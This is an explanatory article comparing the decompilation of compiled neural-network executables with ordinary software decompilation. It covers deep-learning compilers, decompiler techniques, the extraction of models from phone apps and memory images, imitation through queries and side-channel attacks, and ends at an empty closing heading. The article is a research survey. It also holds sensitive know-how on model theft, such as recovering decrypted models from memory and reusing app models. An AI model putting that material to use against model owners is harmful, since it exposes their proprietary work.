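# Reverse engineering compiled neural networks, compared with decompiling ordinary software

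## Neural network models, compilers and decompilers

Reverse engineering a compiled neural network means recovering its structure and the numbers it learned in training from the program that runs it. Engineers compile networks so that they run fast, or run at all, on phones, microcontrollers and ordinary processors. The compiled program is machine code, which contains no plain description of the original model. Researchers call such a program a deep neural network (DNN) executable. Since 2022, a few groups have built decompilers that turn DNN executables back into usable models. These decompilers borrow from the design of deep-learning compilers and from much older methods of analysing binary programs.

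### A network as a graph of operators

A trained network is a set of mathematical steps in a known order. Each step, called an operator, takes one or more arrays of numbers (tensors) and produces another. Matrix multiplication is an operator, and so is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network can be represented as a computation graph, where the nodes are operators and the edges are the data flowing between them.

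Weights and attributes complete the description. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has many millions of them. Attributes are numbers that the designer chooses for an operator, such as the size of a filter. In *DnD*, which presents one of the decompilers, Wu, Kim and colleagues distinguish both from settings such as the learning rate, which control training but have no effect on the finished network and leave no trace in its code.

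As an example Wu and colleagues print the graph of a small version of ResNet, a well-known image classifier. It takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and ends in ten scores, one per class, with a run of convolutions, ReLUs and additions in between. The first convolution has 16 filters. Each filter is a block of 27 weights, 3 by 3 for each of the three colour channels. To compute one output number, the operator lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 27 products and adds one more learned number, the bias. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. As a formula:

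```
Y[o, i, j] = B[o] + Σc Σu Σv  W[o, c, u, v] · X[c, i + u − 1, j + v − 1]
```

X is the image, W the weights, B the biases and Y the output; o picks the filter, i and j the position in the output, c the colour channel, and u and v (each running from 0 to 2) the position inside the filter. The "− 1" comes from the padding attribute, a one-pixel border of zeros that lets the filter be centred on pixels at the image's edge. Another attribute, the stride, is how far the filter moves each time. A stride of 2 would replace i and j with 2i and 2j, and halve the height and width of the output. This operator has 432 weights and 16 biases and performs about 442,000 multiplications per image. A programmer writing it out naively would need six nested loops, one for each index, and a seventh to handle several images at once.

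Tools usually exchange networks in a file format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), whose specification defines a portable, serialised form of a computation graph. The documentation's example is a linear regression with two operators: `MatMul` multiplies the inputs by the coefficients, and `Add` adds the bias. According to Microsoft's *Graphs and IR*, an ONNX file lists the operators as nodes and stores the learned weights beside them as constant tensors called "initializers". Anyone with the file can therefore read the whole model. Wu and colleagues counted 174 operators in the standard, and the number was still growing. Compilers accept ONNX as input, and several decompilers aim to produce it as output.

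### What a deep-learning compiler does

A deep-learning compiler takes a computation graph and produces code for a particular processor. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) divides the work into a frontend that reads the model, a middle-end that optimises it and a backend that emits code. Between these stages, the compiler holds the program in intermediate representations, internal notations that start close to the graph and end close to the hardware.

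The early optimisations act on the graph as a whole. One of them, constant folding, computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. For example, once training is over, batch normalisation takes the output of a convolution, subtracts a constant *μ*, multiplies by a constant *a* and adds a constant *β*. A compiler can absorb these steps into the convolution by replacing its weights W with *a*W and its bias B with *a*(B − *μ*) + *β*. The outputs stay the same up to rounding, but the program no longer contains the batch normalisation or the original values of W and B.

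Operator fusion merges neighbouring operators so the processor does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. For example, a convolution followed by a ReLU becomes one piece of code that applies the ReLU to each number as the convolution produces it. *TVM* (Chen, Moreau and colleagues, 2018) gives rules for which operators can merge. Operators that map each element separately, such as addition, can fuse with one another. A reduction, such as a sum, can fuse with elementwise operators that feed it, and a convolution can fuse with elementwise operators that follow it. A sort cannot fuse with any other operator. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 2 times from fusion on a graphics processor.

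How much compilation speeds up a network depends heavily on the network's structure. When Wen and colleagues compiled a chain of elementwise operators with TorchInductor, the PyTorch framework's compiler, its running time on a graphics processor fell from 1.10 to 0.13 milliseconds. An attention block, the core component of language models, ran no faster, because nearly all its time went into multiplication routines that specialists had already tuned by hand.

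After the graph-level work, the compiler lowers the operators, translating them into simpler operations and then into loops. For example, the compiler that Rotem, Fix and colleagues (2018) describe in *Glow* rewrites a fully connected layer as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. A new processor then needs to support only a few basic operations instead of hundreds of operators. Rotem and colleagues optimise the graph before producing any loops because a general-purpose compiler works only with loops and memory accesses, and they found it "difficult to reverse engineer a sequence of 7 loops into a convolution". This reconstruction, which they discuss as a problem in compiler design, is almost exactly what a model decompiler has to do.

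The compiler must also decide how the loops run, which is called the schedule. Chen and colleagues give the example of multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. The plain version has three nested loops of 1,024 steps each. Another version splits the matrices into 8 by 8 blocks that fit in small, fast memory. It has six loops, three of 128 steps over the blocks and three of 8 steps inside them. The code looks quite different, although it does the same arithmetic. Each operator has a great many possible schedules, and TVM searches among them with a machine-learning model that predicts how fast each candidate will run.

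The compiler also chooses how to arrange tensors in memory. It may store a tensor with 112 channels of 28 by 28 values one channel after another. Or it may interleave the channels in 28 groups of four, so that one instruction can fetch values from four channels together. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found the interleaved layout in code generated by TVM. Compilers rearrange weights too, so their order in the executable can differ from their order in the original file. Some compilers also quantise the model at this stage, storing its numbers as small integers instead of floating-point values.

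In the last stage, code generation, TVM and Glow pass their optimised loops to LLVM, a general-purpose compiler toolkit, which turns them into instructions for x86 or Arm processors. Each operator, or group of fused operators, typically becomes one function in the finished program (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022, *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*). Other compilers, such as NNFusion, can instead link in ready-made libraries of operator code. Many products skip ahead-of-time compilation and ship a generic interpreter with the model in a data file.

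### The compilers and their present state

Four compilers recur in the research on decompiling models. TVM came out of the University of Washington, where most of Chen's co-authors worked, though Liu and colleagues credit it to Amazon, which employed two of the co-authors. It has belonged to the Apache Software Foundation since 2020 and is still actively developed. The minutes in the foundation's *TVM* (2026) record about 100 code changes a month and date version 0.24 to May 2026. The foundation has since released version 0.25 (*Apache TVM v0.25.0*). TVM's internals have changed considerably since 2018. A compiled model now runs under a small virtual machine with four instructions. According to Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture*, this machine does no mathematics itself and only calls the compiled operators in the right order.

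XLA, which Google started, is also active, and its repository received changes in April 2026. The OpenXLA project now develops it and lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA among its contributors.

The owner of PyTorch's *Glow*, a compiler from Facebook, archived its repository on 1 July 2025, according to a notice on the repository page, so the code remains readable but takes no more changes. Microsoft's NNFusion looks dormant, though nobody has announced its end. As of spring 2025, the last code change listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, was from September 2024.

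Wu, Liu and Li and their colleagues all tested their decompilers on Glow's output, so part of the published evidence concerns a compiler that is no longer being developed. Glow executables may still be in use, however. Wu and colleagues note that the chip maker NXP built a customised Glow into its development kit for microcontrollers, and such devices stay in service for years.

### Machine code, disassembly and decompilation

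A processor executes machine code, a string of bytes that encodes very small steps: load a number, add two numbers, jump elsewhere if the result is zero. Each family of processors has its own encoding. On a 64-bit x86 processor, these five bytes form a complete function:

```
8D 44 7F 01 C3
```

A disassembler translates each machine instruction from bytes into one readable instruction. For this function it prints `lea eax, [rdi+rdi*2+1]` and then `ret`. `rdi` is a register, a storage slot inside the processor, which on Linux holds the function's argument; `eax` holds the result. Disassembly is mostly mechanical, but x86 instructions vary in length from 1 to 15 bytes and data can be mixed in with the code, so a tool that starts reading at the wrong byte prints nonsense.

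A decompiler then produces a higher-level description, usually text resembling the programming language C. For the five bytes above, it would print something like `return 3 * a + 1;`, where `a` is a name the decompiler made up. On a real program, it finds where each function begins and ends, maps the possible jumps within it (the control-flow graph), groups registers and memory slots into variables, guesses their types, and rewrites jumps as `if` statements and loops. Much of this is guesswork because, as Liu and colleagues note, a C compiler discards local variables, types, symbol tables and high-level control structures.

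A newly compiled program may contain a symbol table, which lists each function's name and address. Developers often strip the program, which deletes this table. The stripped program runs exactly as before, but an analyst sees only a label built from a function's address instead of a name such as `check_password`.

The best-known commercial tool is IDA Pro, a disassembler from the Belgian company Hex-Rays, which also sells a decompiler for it. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released in 2019, is free and open source and includes both a disassembler and a decompiler. Security analysts use these programs to find out what malware does, to look for vulnerabilities in software whose source code they cannot get, and to see what a vendor's patch changed. Others use them to make new software work with an old, undocumented program. In nearly all of these uses, a person reads the output,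 renaming variables and adding notes as each function's purpose becomes clear.

### Three ways to analyse a program

Model decompilers rely on three further techniques, all of them in use on ordinary software long before anyone applied them to neural networks.

Symbolic execution runs code on symbols instead of numbers. If the five-byte function is given the symbol *x* as its argument, the result is the formula 3*x* + 1, which covers every possible input at once. A function that computes ReLU with a jump yields two results, 0 if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise, and the analysis has to follow both. Ten such branches in a row can produce 1,024 separate paths. Analysts call this growth path explosion, and it is the main reason symbolic execution is slow on large programs.

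Taint analysis traces which instructions and data contribute to a chosen value. Take four steps of a program:

```
a = input[0]
w = weight[0]
n = n + 1
s = a * w
```

The analysis works backwards from `s`, keeping the multiplication and the two loads and dropping the third line, which only updates a counter. It can also run forwards, from an input to everything that input affects. Liu and colleagues use taint analysis to shorten a long record of instructions, so that symbolic execution has less to process.

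Dynamic analysis means running the program and recording which instructions execute, which memory addresses they touch and what values pass through. If one function writes a block of numbers to an address and another function then reads the same block, the recording shows that the first function's output is the second's input. An analyst might struggle to establish this from the code alone (static analysis). Dynamic analysis needs a machine or an emulator that can run the program, and it covers only the code that runs. If an analyst records a login program while typing a wrong password, the recording doesn't include what the program does after a correct one.

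## The forms in which models are shipped and the ways they are reverse engineered

The form in which a model is shipped determines which of these techniques an analyst needs. A trained network can reach a device as a data file, as a data file with a program that reads it, or as machine code, and it also exists in the device's memory while it runs. A "machine-learning artifact" is any file, program or block of memory that embodies a trained model. Some artifacts allow anyone with the right software to read the whole model specification, meaning the operators, their connections, dimensions and attributes, and the weights. Others contain only instructions and unlabelled numbers.

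### What the analyst holds

The simplest artifact is a model file. Like the ONNX files described above, it gives the analyst the whole specification, provided that some program can read the format. Phone apps contain many formats. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020), a survey of Android apps, lists five common encodings as well as formats that companies invented to make copying harder. File names are a poor guide, since 24 of 100 apps checked by hand in the survey followed no clear naming convention. The analyst must also find out what the inputs and outputs mean, and this information is often in the app's code rather than the model (Nayan, Guo et al., 2024, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*).

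A model file cannot run by itself. In interpreter-based deployment, the developer ships it with a runtime library that has one general-purpose function for each type of operator. When the app runs, the library reads the file, builds the computation graph in memory and calls the functions in order. Nearly everything specific to the network is in the file. The library's machine code is the same for every model, so an analyst can learn from it how convolution works in general but nothing about this particular network. Some vendors use proprietary file formats, as NXP does for its DeepViewRT runtime. The analyst must then either work out the format or watch the library run, as Wu, Zou and colleagues do in *NEUROSCOPE*.

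Ahead-of-time compilation removes the model file. If a network has two convolutions, one with 3 by 3 filters and one with 1 by 1 filters, an interpreter-based program runs the same convolution function twice with different arguments. A DNN executable has a separate function for each, and Wu and colleagues note that the two functions also differ in control flow and memory accesses. The analyst has only machine code and blocks of numbers, and must work out the operator types, their attributes, the connections between them and the correct arrangement of the weights.

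An interpreter takes up space, spends time parsing the model file and misses chances to tailor the code to each operator. But one interpreter library can run any model and pass part of the work to an accelerator chip, and Wu, Zou and colleagues report that edge devices widely use interpreters for these reasons. A few toolkits fall between interpreting and compiling. Xiaomi's MACE can turn a model into C++ code, which the developer then compiles into the app, while Tencent's NCNN keeps a data file but strips all the text from it.

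Finally, a running model has to be in memory, whatever its form on disk. An analyst who copies that memory may find an intact model file, already decrypted. The weights may instead be scattered among objects that a framework such as PyTorch created, and the analyst then has to work out which numbers belong to which layer, and in what shape.

### TFLite, the borderline case

TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's framework for phones and microcontrollers, uses an interpreter. A converter turns the trained model into a `.tflite` file, which the runtime library reads. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as compilation. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks and defences, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) write that TFLite compiles models into a form that people cannot read, so an attacker has to rebuild the original from binary code. Wu and colleagues, however,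 left such files out of their decompiler's scope because they consider the model easy to infer from the file.

The best test of these views is REOM, a tool that converts TFLite models into PyTorch models. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*. TFLite's runtime computes only outputs, and they wanted a "debuggable" model, one that can also compute gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each input value would alter the output, and white-box attacks use it to find changes that fool the network.

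REOM first uses an existing tool, tf2onnx, to convert the `.tflite` file to ONNX. It then prunes and translates the parts of the graph that prevent conversion to a debuggable PyTorch model, and uses another existing tool, onnx2pytorch, to produce the final model. REOM successfully converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks that relied on a substitute model, and needed input changes only a hundredth as large.

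REOM is reverse engineering because it restores an ability that deployment had removed. But it is hard to call it decompilation in the sense that applies to DNN executables, because no step examines machine code. REOM starts with an off-the-shelf converter, which works because the file already names each operator and stores its weights.

Translating a `.tflite` file into another framework's format is better called "conversion" than "decompilation", although there is a reasonable case for the wider usage. Like Java bytecode, a `.tflite` file is in a public format and is run by an interpreter, and programmers call the translation of bytecode into Java source "decompilation". However, a Java decompiler has to reconstruct loops and expressions from jumps and stack operations, whereas a TFLite converter can read from the file that an operator is a convolution with a stride of 2. The difficulties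 in conversion come from mismatches between the two frameworks' sets of operators. REOM's 92.6% therefore does not indicate how well anyone can decompile an ahead-of-time executable.

### Decompilation and its alternatives

Decompilation is one of several ways to obtain a model that its owner has not published. These methods differ in what the analyst needs at the start and in how much of the model's specification they recover.

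| Method | Access needed | Prior knowledge needed | What the analyst obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or converting a model file | The app package or the device's storage | The file format, and the key to an encrypted file | The whole specification |
| Recovery from memory | The device's memory while the model is loaded | How the format or framework arranges a model in memory | The whole specification, in favourable cases |
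| Imitation through queries | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Usually, data resembling the training data | A substitute with similar outputs |
| Side-channel analysis | Physical proximity, or a program on the same machine | Often an identical device for practice; the architecture, before any weights | Usually the architecture; sometimes weights, often at reduced precision |
| Decompilation | The executable and, for some tools, a way to run it | For most tools, the compiler family; nothing about the model | The whole specification, if it succeeds |

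Decompilation requires considerable access. Li and colleagues assume an analyst who has extracted the complete executable, can run it and can monitor its memory. The analyst can begin without knowing the architecture or having any training data, and needs only a trivial input in the right format to run the program. If the owner keeps the model on a server and exposes only a web interface, an outsider has no executable to decompile and is mostly limited to queries.

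### Models taken from phone apps

Researchers discussing the theft of on-device models most readily cite measurements of model files, not DNN executables. The earliest study that Nayan and colleagues describe, from 2019, covered 16,500 Google Play apps and found 211 models, of which 19.2% were encrypted.

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 with machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) had unprotected models. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection, since a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it. They detected encryption by measuring entropy, which is how random a file's bytes look. Encrypted files come very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while most unencrypted models fell between 3.5 and 7.5. On Google Play, 26% of machine-learning apps protected their models, compared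 with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

Encryption gives a model little protection once the app has decrypted it for use. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and inserted code that inspected large blocks of memory just before the apps released them. They recognised models by telltale text, such as "conv1" or "TFL3", or by a block's size, which usually matched that of the encrypted file. One lending app encrypted each model separately, packed the results into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the decrypted models were still in memory.

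Sun and colleagues report that they extracted models from 66% of protected apps, but the sample was small. They tried 82 apps and got the machine-learning function to run in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They captured models from 18 of the 29, or 62%. Because apps often share models, they estimated that these captures affected 347 apps.

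Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built DeMistify, a tool that lets an attacker use an app's model without extracting it. In most Android apps, the model runs in a native library, which the app's Java code calls through a small set of functions. DeMistify identifies the library, traces the calls back to the highest-level Java functions that start the service, and works out their order and arguments. It then generates a script that makes the app run its own model on a picture the attacker chooses. Starting from 427,471 free apps collected in September 2021, Ren and colleagues tested the tool on 1,511 that had machine-learning services and obtained meaningful results from 1,250.

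That 82.73% success rate is a share of apps, not of extracted models. An attacker gains unlimited use of the model, but this does not by itself reveal the operators or weights. This kind of reuse can work even when the model's format is secret, and 88.43% of 821 apps with custom model formats were open to it.

Newer figures are scarce. Tsiatsikas and colleagues take theirs from a 2024 study by Nayan and colleagues of about 210,000 Android apps. Extraction from app packages succeeded for 48.81% of all models, and for 33.83% when each distinct model was counted once. The gap suggests that models shared by many apps were easier to extract. These figures are shares of models, whereas Sun and colleagues' 41% is a share of apps, so comparing them doesn't show whether protection improved between 2020 and 2024.

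### Models recovered from memory images

Criminal investigators and security teams may also need to recover a model, for instance to check whether someone has planted a backdoor in a car's traffic-sign recogniser. Georgia Tech explains that such models are often proprietary and that frequent updates make it hard to obtain the version that was running, so examining the manufacturer's copy may not be enough.

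In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) start from a memory image, a copy of everything in the machine's memory at one moment. Their tool searches the memory of the Python process for the object at the root of the model, and collects the names and shapes of the layers. In the paper's example, nothing in these objects leads directly to the weights, so the tool also searches for blocks of data that fit the layers' shapes. For example, a first layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 over three colour channels needs a tensor of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, or 864 weights. Oygenblik and colleagues tested the method on several versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, and recovered 30 models from main memory and graphics memory with 100% accuracy. They could also load the recovered models into a live process and run them.

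The search relies on objects that the framework leaves in memory. An ahead-of-time executable normally runs without TensorFlow or PyTorch, so its memory contains the weights but not the framework objects that show where they are. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier tools, including decompilers, recover a model in a universal format but leave out the surrounding program code, which analysts need to reuse the model or apply white-box analysis to it.

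### Imitation through queries

Someone who can only use a model can still try to train a copy. In the terms of Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, the original is the target model *M* and the copy is the substitute *M′*. The attacker sends *B* inputs to the target, records the answers, and trains the substitute to make the total disagreement small:

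```
L = Σi ℓ( M′(xi), M(xi) ),   i = 1, …, B
```

Here ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are. Fidelity is how closely the substitute matches the target, for example the share of new inputs to which both models give the same label. Networks with different operators and weights can give almost the same outputs, so high fidelity does not mean the attacker has found the original specification. However, Nayan and colleagues describe some attacks that do recover internal details, using queries that reveal the type of activation function and others that recover the parameters of some popular classes of model.

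Papers disagree somewhat about what the attacker must know beforehand. Wu and colleagues write that query-based attacks require knowledge of the model's structure and a great deal of computation. But Nayan and colleagues describe a method, Knockoff Nets, that requires neither the type of model nor its training data. The accounts differ partly because an attacker who only wants similar behaviour can choose any suitable structure for the substitute.

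Data may be the harder requirement for copying a model through queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2024) reports that access to data like the target's training data affects success more than the choice of queries. An attacker imitating a classifier of medical scans would therefore want a large collection of medical scans, but gathering one is much of the work the theft was meant to avoid. A decompiler does not need such data, because it reads the weights from the program.

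### What side channels reveal

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as running time, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, that depends on what a chip is computing. Attackers usually recover weights from power measurements by testing guesses. Suppose a chip multiplies a known input of 3 by an unknown 8-bit weight. A weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones, while a weight of 4 gives 12, which is 1100 and has two. Attackers commonly assume that power consumption varies with the number of ones. They measure the power for many inputs, calculate the pattern expected for each of the 256 possible weights, and keep the weight that best matches the measurements.

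To do this, the attacker has to know which multiplication is happening and what its input is, so every weight-recovery attack that Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) classify in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it. Errors also accumulate, since a wrong weight in one layer makes the predicted inputs to the next layer wrong. Several attacks recovered all 8 bits of integer weights, but those on 32-bit floating-point weights recovered only 7 or 8 bits. The general setting also requires the attacker to be close to a device without countermeasures and to have an identical one to practise on.

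Other attacks run as software on the same machine as the model. In a cache attack called Flush+Reload, the attacker's program removes a piece of shared library code from the processor's cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read the code again. A quick read means another program has used that code in the meantime. An attacker who monitors the functions of a machine-learning library this way can reconstruct the model's sequence of layers, provided the attacker's program and the one running the model share the library's memory.

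Compiling a model does not necessarily hide its architecture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that used the running time of each operator to infer the architectures of TVM-compiled models on a mobile graphics processor. It was 100% accurate at a fixed optimisation level, and 97.2% accurate even when the operators' names had been obfuscated. Timing attacks of this kind recover the architecture but not the weights, so they do at most part of what a decompiler does.

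Many of these attacks are hard to check. Nayan and colleagues list 14 that use side channels or intercept data moving between components. Only three had public code, and the team reproduced two.

### Reverse engineering in interpretability research

In interpretability research, "reverse engineering" means working out what algorithm a network carries out when the researcher already has its operators and weights. A decompiler is finished with the first convolution of the small ResNet from the previous section once it has put the weights and biases in the right order. An interpretability researcher would start with those values, and might ask which filters respond to edges and how later layers combine the edges into the outline of a wheel or an ear. In this sense, a perfectly decompiled network is no easier to understand than one whose owner published it.

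## How decompiling a model differs from decompiling ordinary software

Model decompilers and ordinary decompilers both start from machine code, and often from the same disassembler, but their jobs differ in five respects:

| | Ordinary software | DNN executable |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the decompiler | C-like statements | A model specification |
| What compilation discards | Names, types, comments, loops and `if` statements | Operator types, connections, dimensions, the original order of the weights |
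| Influence of the input on which code runs | Large | Small, for most operators |
| Typical computation | Integers, pointers and text | Floating-point sums and products in nested loops |
| Usual test of success | Whether a person can follow the code | Whether the rebuilt model gives the same outputs |

### What ordinary decompilers can recover

No decompiler can handle every possible program correctly. Liu and colleagues call software decompilation "fundamentally undecidable", citing *Decompilation of Binary Programs*, a 1995 paper by Cristina Cifuentes and John Gough. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Mendis, Bosboom and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Helium*, a paper on a tool for recovering image filters from programs such as Photoshop. Separating code from data in a stripped x86 program is equivalent to the halting problem, the question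 of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If a loop comes just before some unidentified bytes, the bytes are code if the loop ends, because the processor will then execute them, but they may be data if it never ends. No general method can determine whether the loop ends.

This limit concerns the worst case, and DNN executables are far from it. Liu and colleagues found no overlapping instructions and no data embedded in the code, even in highly optimised executables. Wu and colleagues add that DNN executables make no system calls and contain no indirect jumps, whose destinations a program computes as it runs. Both groups could therefore rely on existing tools for the first stage of the analysis, which is often the most error-prone stage for ordinary programs.

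Compiling permanently removes some information, even from programs that are easy to decompile. According to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2022), decompilers can reconstruct the structure of code deterministically, but comments, variable names and custom types are "technically impossible to recover". If two versions of a function differ only in whether a variable is called `price` or `mass`, the compiler can produce identical bytes for both. A tool can only predict a likely name from how the code uses the variable.

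Readable output may also be wrong. If a decompiler misjudges the size of a data structure by four bytes, a person may still follow the code, but a recompiled version would read the wrong field. Liu and colleagues wrote that decompiled C mainly helped people understand programs, and that producing C fit for recompilation was very challenging. The four works they cite for the second claim are mostly about a related problem, turning an executable into assembly code or another low-level form that a tool can modify and rebuild, so they are indirect evidence about C.

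Language models have since become a common way to address these weaknesses. In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues describe DecGPT, which repairs errors in decompiled code so that it can be recompiled automatically. LmPa and DeGPT combine a language model with program analysis to supply more meaningful variable names, and ReSym and TypeForge recover programmer-defined structures. LLM4Decompile uses a language model for the whole translation from binary to source, and WaDec does something similar for WebAssembly, a binary format that web browsers run. These tools make the distinction between recovering code and predicting it less clear. A predicted name can be useful even if it differs from the original, but a predicted statement has to compute the right thing, and reading it is not a reliable way to check that.

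### From statements to operators

Liu and colleagues describe ordinary decompilation as, broadly, a line-by-line translation of machine instructions into C statements. A perfect decompiler of this kind would turn the first convolution of the small ResNet described earlier into six or seven nested loops around a multiplication and an addition, with no mention of convolution, stride or padding. A person who knew neural networks might recognise the loops as a convolution, but would still have to find the 432 weights, put them in the right order and work out which operator comes next.

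Compilation removes the labels from this information, but much of it survives in another form. A filter's width may become the number of times a loop repeats, and a stride becomes the distance between memory addresses. Li and colleagues show a function compiled by TVM that checks the shapes of its arguments before doing any work. It compares values in memory with the hexadecimal numbers `70`, `1c` and `1c` (112, 28 and 28 in decimal), which are the channels, height and width of a tensor. Glow's code has no such checks. An average-pooling operator replaces each patch of its input with the patch's average. In another example, the decompiled code of one such operator repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49, so the patch must be 7 by 7.

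The connections between operators are harder to see, because they do not appear inside any operator's function. An analyst can find them by recording which memory each function reads and writes.

A model decompiler has an advantage over an ordinary one because the information that compilation removes completely, such as layer names, is not needed to run the recovered model. Everything that affects the network's output must remain in the executable in some form, or the executable would not work. In ordinary software, names are much of what the analyst wants, because they record what the programmer thought the code was for.

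### Four properties of DNN executables

*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of DNN executables to explain why obfuscators designed for general software protect compiled models badly. All four help an analyst in some way, but the last two also cause trouble for ordinary tools.

**Explicit operator functions.** Each operator or fused group typically becomes one function, whose arguments are pointers to the blocks of memory that hold the input, the weights and the output. An analyst can therefore study each operator separately, calling its function with made-up numbers and watching which memory it reads and writes. Functions in ordinary programs don't match tasks this way, since one function may do half of one task or parts of several. Li and colleagues found that even DNN compilers sometimes split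 one operator, such as softmax or average pooling, across several functions, and that these splits accounted for 36.2% of their tool's mistakes in naming operators.

Ordinary programs branch on their input, but most neural network operators perform the same steps whatever numbers they receive. Even ReLU and max pooling, which select the larger of several values, can be compiled without branches. On x86 processors, the `MAXPS` instruction compares four pairs of numbers and keeps the larger of each pair without a jump. A single random input is then enough to run practically all the code, which removes the main weakness of dynamic analysis and avoids much of the path explosion in symbolic execution.

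The property does not always hold, however. Wu and colleagues found conditional jumps in convolutions with padding, where the code checks whether it has reached the border of zeros. These jumps depend on the position in the image, not on the pixel values, so one input still covers both branches. Operators that sort or search are harder to handle. Non-maximum suppression, for example, chooses among overlapping boxes in an object detector, and its next step depends on how the values compare. Wu and colleagues' method could not capture such operators.

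A run that executes all of a model's code may still not read all of its weights. An embedding operator looks up each word of a text in a large table of weights, so one sentence reads only the rows for its own words. The analyst has to find the table's full extent another way.

**Floating-point computation.** An operator combines inputs and weights using floating-point operations. Zhong and colleagues say this helps the analyst, because several standard obfuscation methods can disguise only integer arithmetic. But it seriously hinders general decompilers. Compilers use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and Wu and colleagues report that existing decompilers do not recognise the mathematics behind them.

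They printed extracts of what the Hex-Rays decompiler made of three compiled convolutions. The first came from TVM and ran on an Arm microcontroller. Its central step is still recognisable as "multiply and add to the total":

```
v20 = v20 + (float)(v25 * *v26);
```

The second was the same convolution compiled by Glow for x86. Inside five nested loops, a single statement nests eight vector multiplications within seven vector additions. Each vector holds four numbers, so this statement computes 32 products. The extract leaves out long stretches of code around it, two of them about 90 lines each. The third, also compiled by Glow for x86, was a convolution with a different filter size and padding, and its loops and conditions were arranged differently from those of the second. A search pattern written for any one of these texts would miss the other two.

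Counting arithmetic operations does not help much in telling operators apart either. Li and colleagues plotted the shares of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions among the arithmetic symbols in each operator's decompiled code, and the different types of operator overlapped heavily. Existing symbolic execution engines did not support the floating-point vector instructions that fill DNN executables, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own.

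**Nested loops over tensors.** Each number in an operator's output comes from the same formula applied to different data, so an analyst who has the formula for one number has nearly the whole operator. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a 2 by 2 filter on a 3 by 3 input. With both stored row by row, the first output is:

```
out[0] = in[0]·w[0] + in[1]·w[1] + in[3]·w[2] + in[4]·w[3]
```

Positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 form two pairs of neighbours, so the filter is 2 by 2. The second pair starts at position 3, so each row of the input has three numbers.

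Loops also create a lot of work for an analysis that follows every pass. Liu and colleagues report that a complete record of the instructions executed in one convolution can reach hundreds of gigabytes. A symbolic execution engine must also consider, at the end of every pass, both leaving the loop and repeating it. Because the loops are regular, Liu and colleagues can record a single pass of the outermost loop, and Wu and colleagues can execute each loop once and treat the running total as a sum over the loop's full range. This shortcut would fail on much ordinary code. For example, in a loop that reads a document character by character, how the program treats a quotation mark may depend on whether an earlier pass found another one.

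### When a decompilation counts as correct

A compiler can accept a recovered model as input, so researchers can test the model by recompiling it. Liu and colleagues rebuild the recovered network in PyTorch, export it as an ONNX file and compile it with the same compiler and settings as the original. They then run both executables on 100 images, each from a different category of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They count the two as identical only if both give the same labels and the same confidence scores, apart from negligible rounding differences.

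Liu and colleagues compare executables because comparing specifications can mislead. A compiler may have fused operators or absorbed a batch normalisation into a convolution, and the recovered specification will differ from the original even if the decompiler made no mistake. The compiler and settings need to match because they can change the order of floating-point additions, which affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. In one case the compiler, NNFusion, failed on the recovered model, so they compared the PyTorch version directly with the executable and accepted differences of up to 0.0001.

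Other groups have used different standards. Wu and colleagues compared the recovered operators and connections with those of the original model, then checked that both models gave the same labels on 10,000 inputs. Comparing operators and connections is a stricter test of structure, but it requires having the original model. Agreement on labels is a weaker test than agreement on scores, since two models can both choose "cat" while one is 60% confident and the other 95%.

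Li and colleagues required matching labels and scores on 500 inputs for most models, without recompiling. For quantised models they required only matching labels, because converting between integers and floating-point numbers makes identical scores impossible. The match rate can also depend on the reference used. Labels from Inceptionv1, an image classifier they recovered from a Glow executable, matched the executable's on 96.4% of inputs and the original ONNX model's on 100%. They attribute the difference in scores mainly to precision lost during compilation.

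A few hundred inputs test a network much more thoroughly than they would test a word processor, where most of the code would never run. Almost every weight in a network takes part in processing each image, so a misplaced block of weights will usually change the scores immediately. However, if a ReLU outputs zero for a particular image, a small mistake in the weights that feed it may have no effect on that image, so it is better to test many varied images than one. A failed test also does not show where the mistake is.

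### Whether a C decompiler is sufficient

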